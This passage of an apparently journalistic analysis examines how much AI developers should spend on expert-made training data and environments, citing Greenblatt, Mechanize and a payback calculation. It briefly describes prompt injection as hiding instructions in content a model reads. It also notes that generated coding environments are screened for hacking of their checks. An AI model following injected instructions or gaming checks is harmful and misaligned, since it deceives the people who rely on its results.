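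Access is a separate problem, because many companies treat their internal records as their main advantage over competitors and refuse to let AI companies train on them. Davidson expects AI companies to offer very high prices for the records, or to train a model that only the company supplying them can use. Companies seem more likely to accept the second offer, but developers would then have to collect much the same expertise again for each customer.

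### What specialists still supply

Reed, formerly a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that AI research itself depends on skills learned from experience, such as designing experiments and running enormous computing clusters. A developer can hire people who have the missing knowledge, but some of it depends on studies that nobody has run, and the developer would have to pay for those. Recording what experts do is also slow. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed would expect the first dataset to take months and the first attempt at using it to fail.

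Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Building them takes red-teamers, people skilled at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are only so many good ones to hire. He warned that developers who try to grow too quickly will "just produce slop".

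In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) call experts' tacit knowledge the bottleneck to further progress. They want specialists to work full-time for months on environments that cover a whole job. For example, an infrastructure engineer has to build systems that keep running when a part fails, and a model won't learn to do that from a simple test of whether the software works today. One engineer at their company, Mechanize, spends about a week building an environment to correct a single failure seen in a leading model, according to Reed.

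Mechanize, like Trajectory Labs, sells environments, and *Sweatshop data is over* ends with a recruitment notice. Both companies benefit if labs believe experts are indispensable, but they also know the work better than most outsiders. Their claims about what is difficult now are more convincing than their claims about how long it will stay difficult.

Spending is weaker evidence of the value of expert data than it looks. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that the two companies were in talks, and Google completed the hiring by September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has cited the price as a sign of what expert data is worth, but he is an investor in Mechanize, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). That article also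 reported that Google would get some of the staff and a non-exclusive licence to the technology, so the price would partly reflect the value of people who know how to build environments.

Demand for experts is still growing. Mercor, which supplies expert-made training data, doubled its annualised revenue from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months, according to Lazarus (2026). The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes figure cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That figure covers much more than environments. Labs that buy this much data presumably find it useful, but their spending doesn't show how much worse their models would be if they bought half as much.

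### Greenblatt's forecast and what happened next

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued against the idea that better environments would soon cause a jump in AI progress. He reasoned that companies had been improving their environments all along, so the existing trend already included those gains. He also expected models to take over environment building gradually, first helping people build mediocre environments and then doing more of the work, rather than suddenly becoming able to build good ones themselves.

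The second prediction has held up fairly well. Alibaba's SWE-Universe pipeline has built almost a million coding environments with automatic checks, according to the Centre for Software Excellence's *MindForge*, though only a language model screens them for hacking. DeepSeek also has its model build training tasks but considers it far from perfect at this. Models now do much of the building, but developers still work hard to find the faults.

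Greenblatt was less accurate about the pace of progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he wrote that he had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025 but now expected it to be faster. He had also underestimated how well models would do on large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The length of task, in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate was about 20 times as long for these projects as on the standard tests, while he had predicted four times.

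He attributed this mainly to models' ability to write their own tests and keep correcting their work against them. This doesn't directly contradict his earlier argument, which was about sudden improvements in training environments. It does show that exact checking helps both during training and when the model is in use. Models' judgement was improving considerably more slowly. Greenblatt was also unsure whether building environments counts as an easily checked task, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is sound. If it doesn't, models will improve more slowly at building environments than at ordinary programming.

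By August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt was giving experts a fairly small role. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that removing the last two doublings of expert-made data would not make a huge difference to AI research ability. He said environments had improved mostly because developers had learned which ones to build and because models did so much of the work. He guessed that labs spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Dwarkesh Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would still stop without it.

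The two claims are compatible, because removing two doublings would leave a quarter of the expert data, whereas the comparison with oil is about having none. A developer needs to know what the next $10,000 of expert time would add, but can't work that out from either claim. Greenblatt suggested a more useful experiment, comparing current methods and very few experts with 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects current methods to do quite well, but this is an informed guess until someone runs the experiment.

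Greenblatt also thinks that training in many varied environments will teach models to learn a job as they do it, even at a company like TSMC. He estimates that a model can already learn as much about a large codebase in an hour as a person learns in a few weeks, but that its understanding then levels off well short of that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. Continually updating a model on one company's work is also difficult. Charlie O'Neill of the training platform Baseten said in a September 2026 conversation, summarised in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, that a model starts to lose older abilities after hundreds of small fine-tuning updates. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

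Automated AI research could speed all of this up, but it hasn't arrived either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. In April, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, about double his previous estimate.

### Expert time that may lose its value

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out a tension in the market for environments. If models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in training so many skills into them beforehand. A developer doesn't need to resolve this uncertainty, though, because expert-built tasks only have to pay for themselves before they become obsolete.

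Suppose a set of tasks costs $120,000 and brings in $20,000 a month through a better product. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain heard, that money buys between 60 and 600 tasks. If the chance that a better model or generator makes the set worthless is h each month, the expected total return is

$20,000 / h

The return is $400,000 if h is 5%, and $100,000, a loss, if h is 20%. The purchase breaks even when h is about 17%, which corresponds to an 89% chance that the set is worthless within a year. A developer who puts that chance at 50% should therefore still buy it.

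If the same set took three years to pay for itself, however, a 29% chance of it becoming worthless within a year would be enough to make it a bad purchase. The developer should therefore favour expert work that recovers its cost within months, and avoid long contracts for tasks that a stronger model may soon do easily.

Some expert work also stays useful longer than a training task does. Real requests with expert-checked answers can test every later model until customers' needs change, and an expert's explanation of what makes a report acceptable can stay useful just as long. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the same September conversation that deciding what people want from AI will be the last part of the work left to people, even if AI does all the technical work.

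### What to buy first

| Type of task | Human input to buy first | What to leave to models | When to cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker, such as repairing formulas | A few hundred real requests, with some held back as a test | Variants, files, reference answers and most checks | More requests no longer improve results on the held-back ones |
| Judged quality, such as a legal memo | Experts' verdicts on finished work, with their reasons | Background documents and routine grading | The judging model agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another |
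| Tacit expertise, such as running a chip factory | Several months from a few working specialists | Variations on the situations they describe | The model succeeds at supervised real work and new specialists find no serious gaps |
| Delayed human outcome, such as a year of tutoring | Participants in a randomised trial, including those who stop using the product | Forecasts and analysis | An early measurement has correctly predicted the results of several trials |

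Tasks with an exact checker need the least expert time. Ordinary users can supply the requests, and an engineer can then spend a few days looking for wrong answers that the checker accepts.

When the quality of work is a matter of judgment, experts can also outline a task and leave the details to a model. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an investor's podcast, describes lawyers from large firms who write a scenario based on a real project and list every email and file it should contain. Models then help fill in the documents. Experts' judgments of quality should still take priority, because a wrong standard spoils every task, whereas a poor scenario spoils only one.

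Tacit expertise is the hardest kind to buy in small amounts. Recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly, so the experts also have to explain their choices and help design the tasks. A developer who can afford only a few days of an expert's time would do better to use them for testing the model than for building a training set.

Many jobs combine several of these types, and the developer should divide the job by type before spending money on any part of it. In a company's month-end accounts, a program can check the totals, but a finance director has to judge whether the commentary explains them, and perhaps only the bookkeeper knows which supplier always sends its invoices late. The developer could generate thousands of exercises on the totals, collect the director's comments on fifty old reports, and pay the bookkeeper to work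 alongside the model for a few months.
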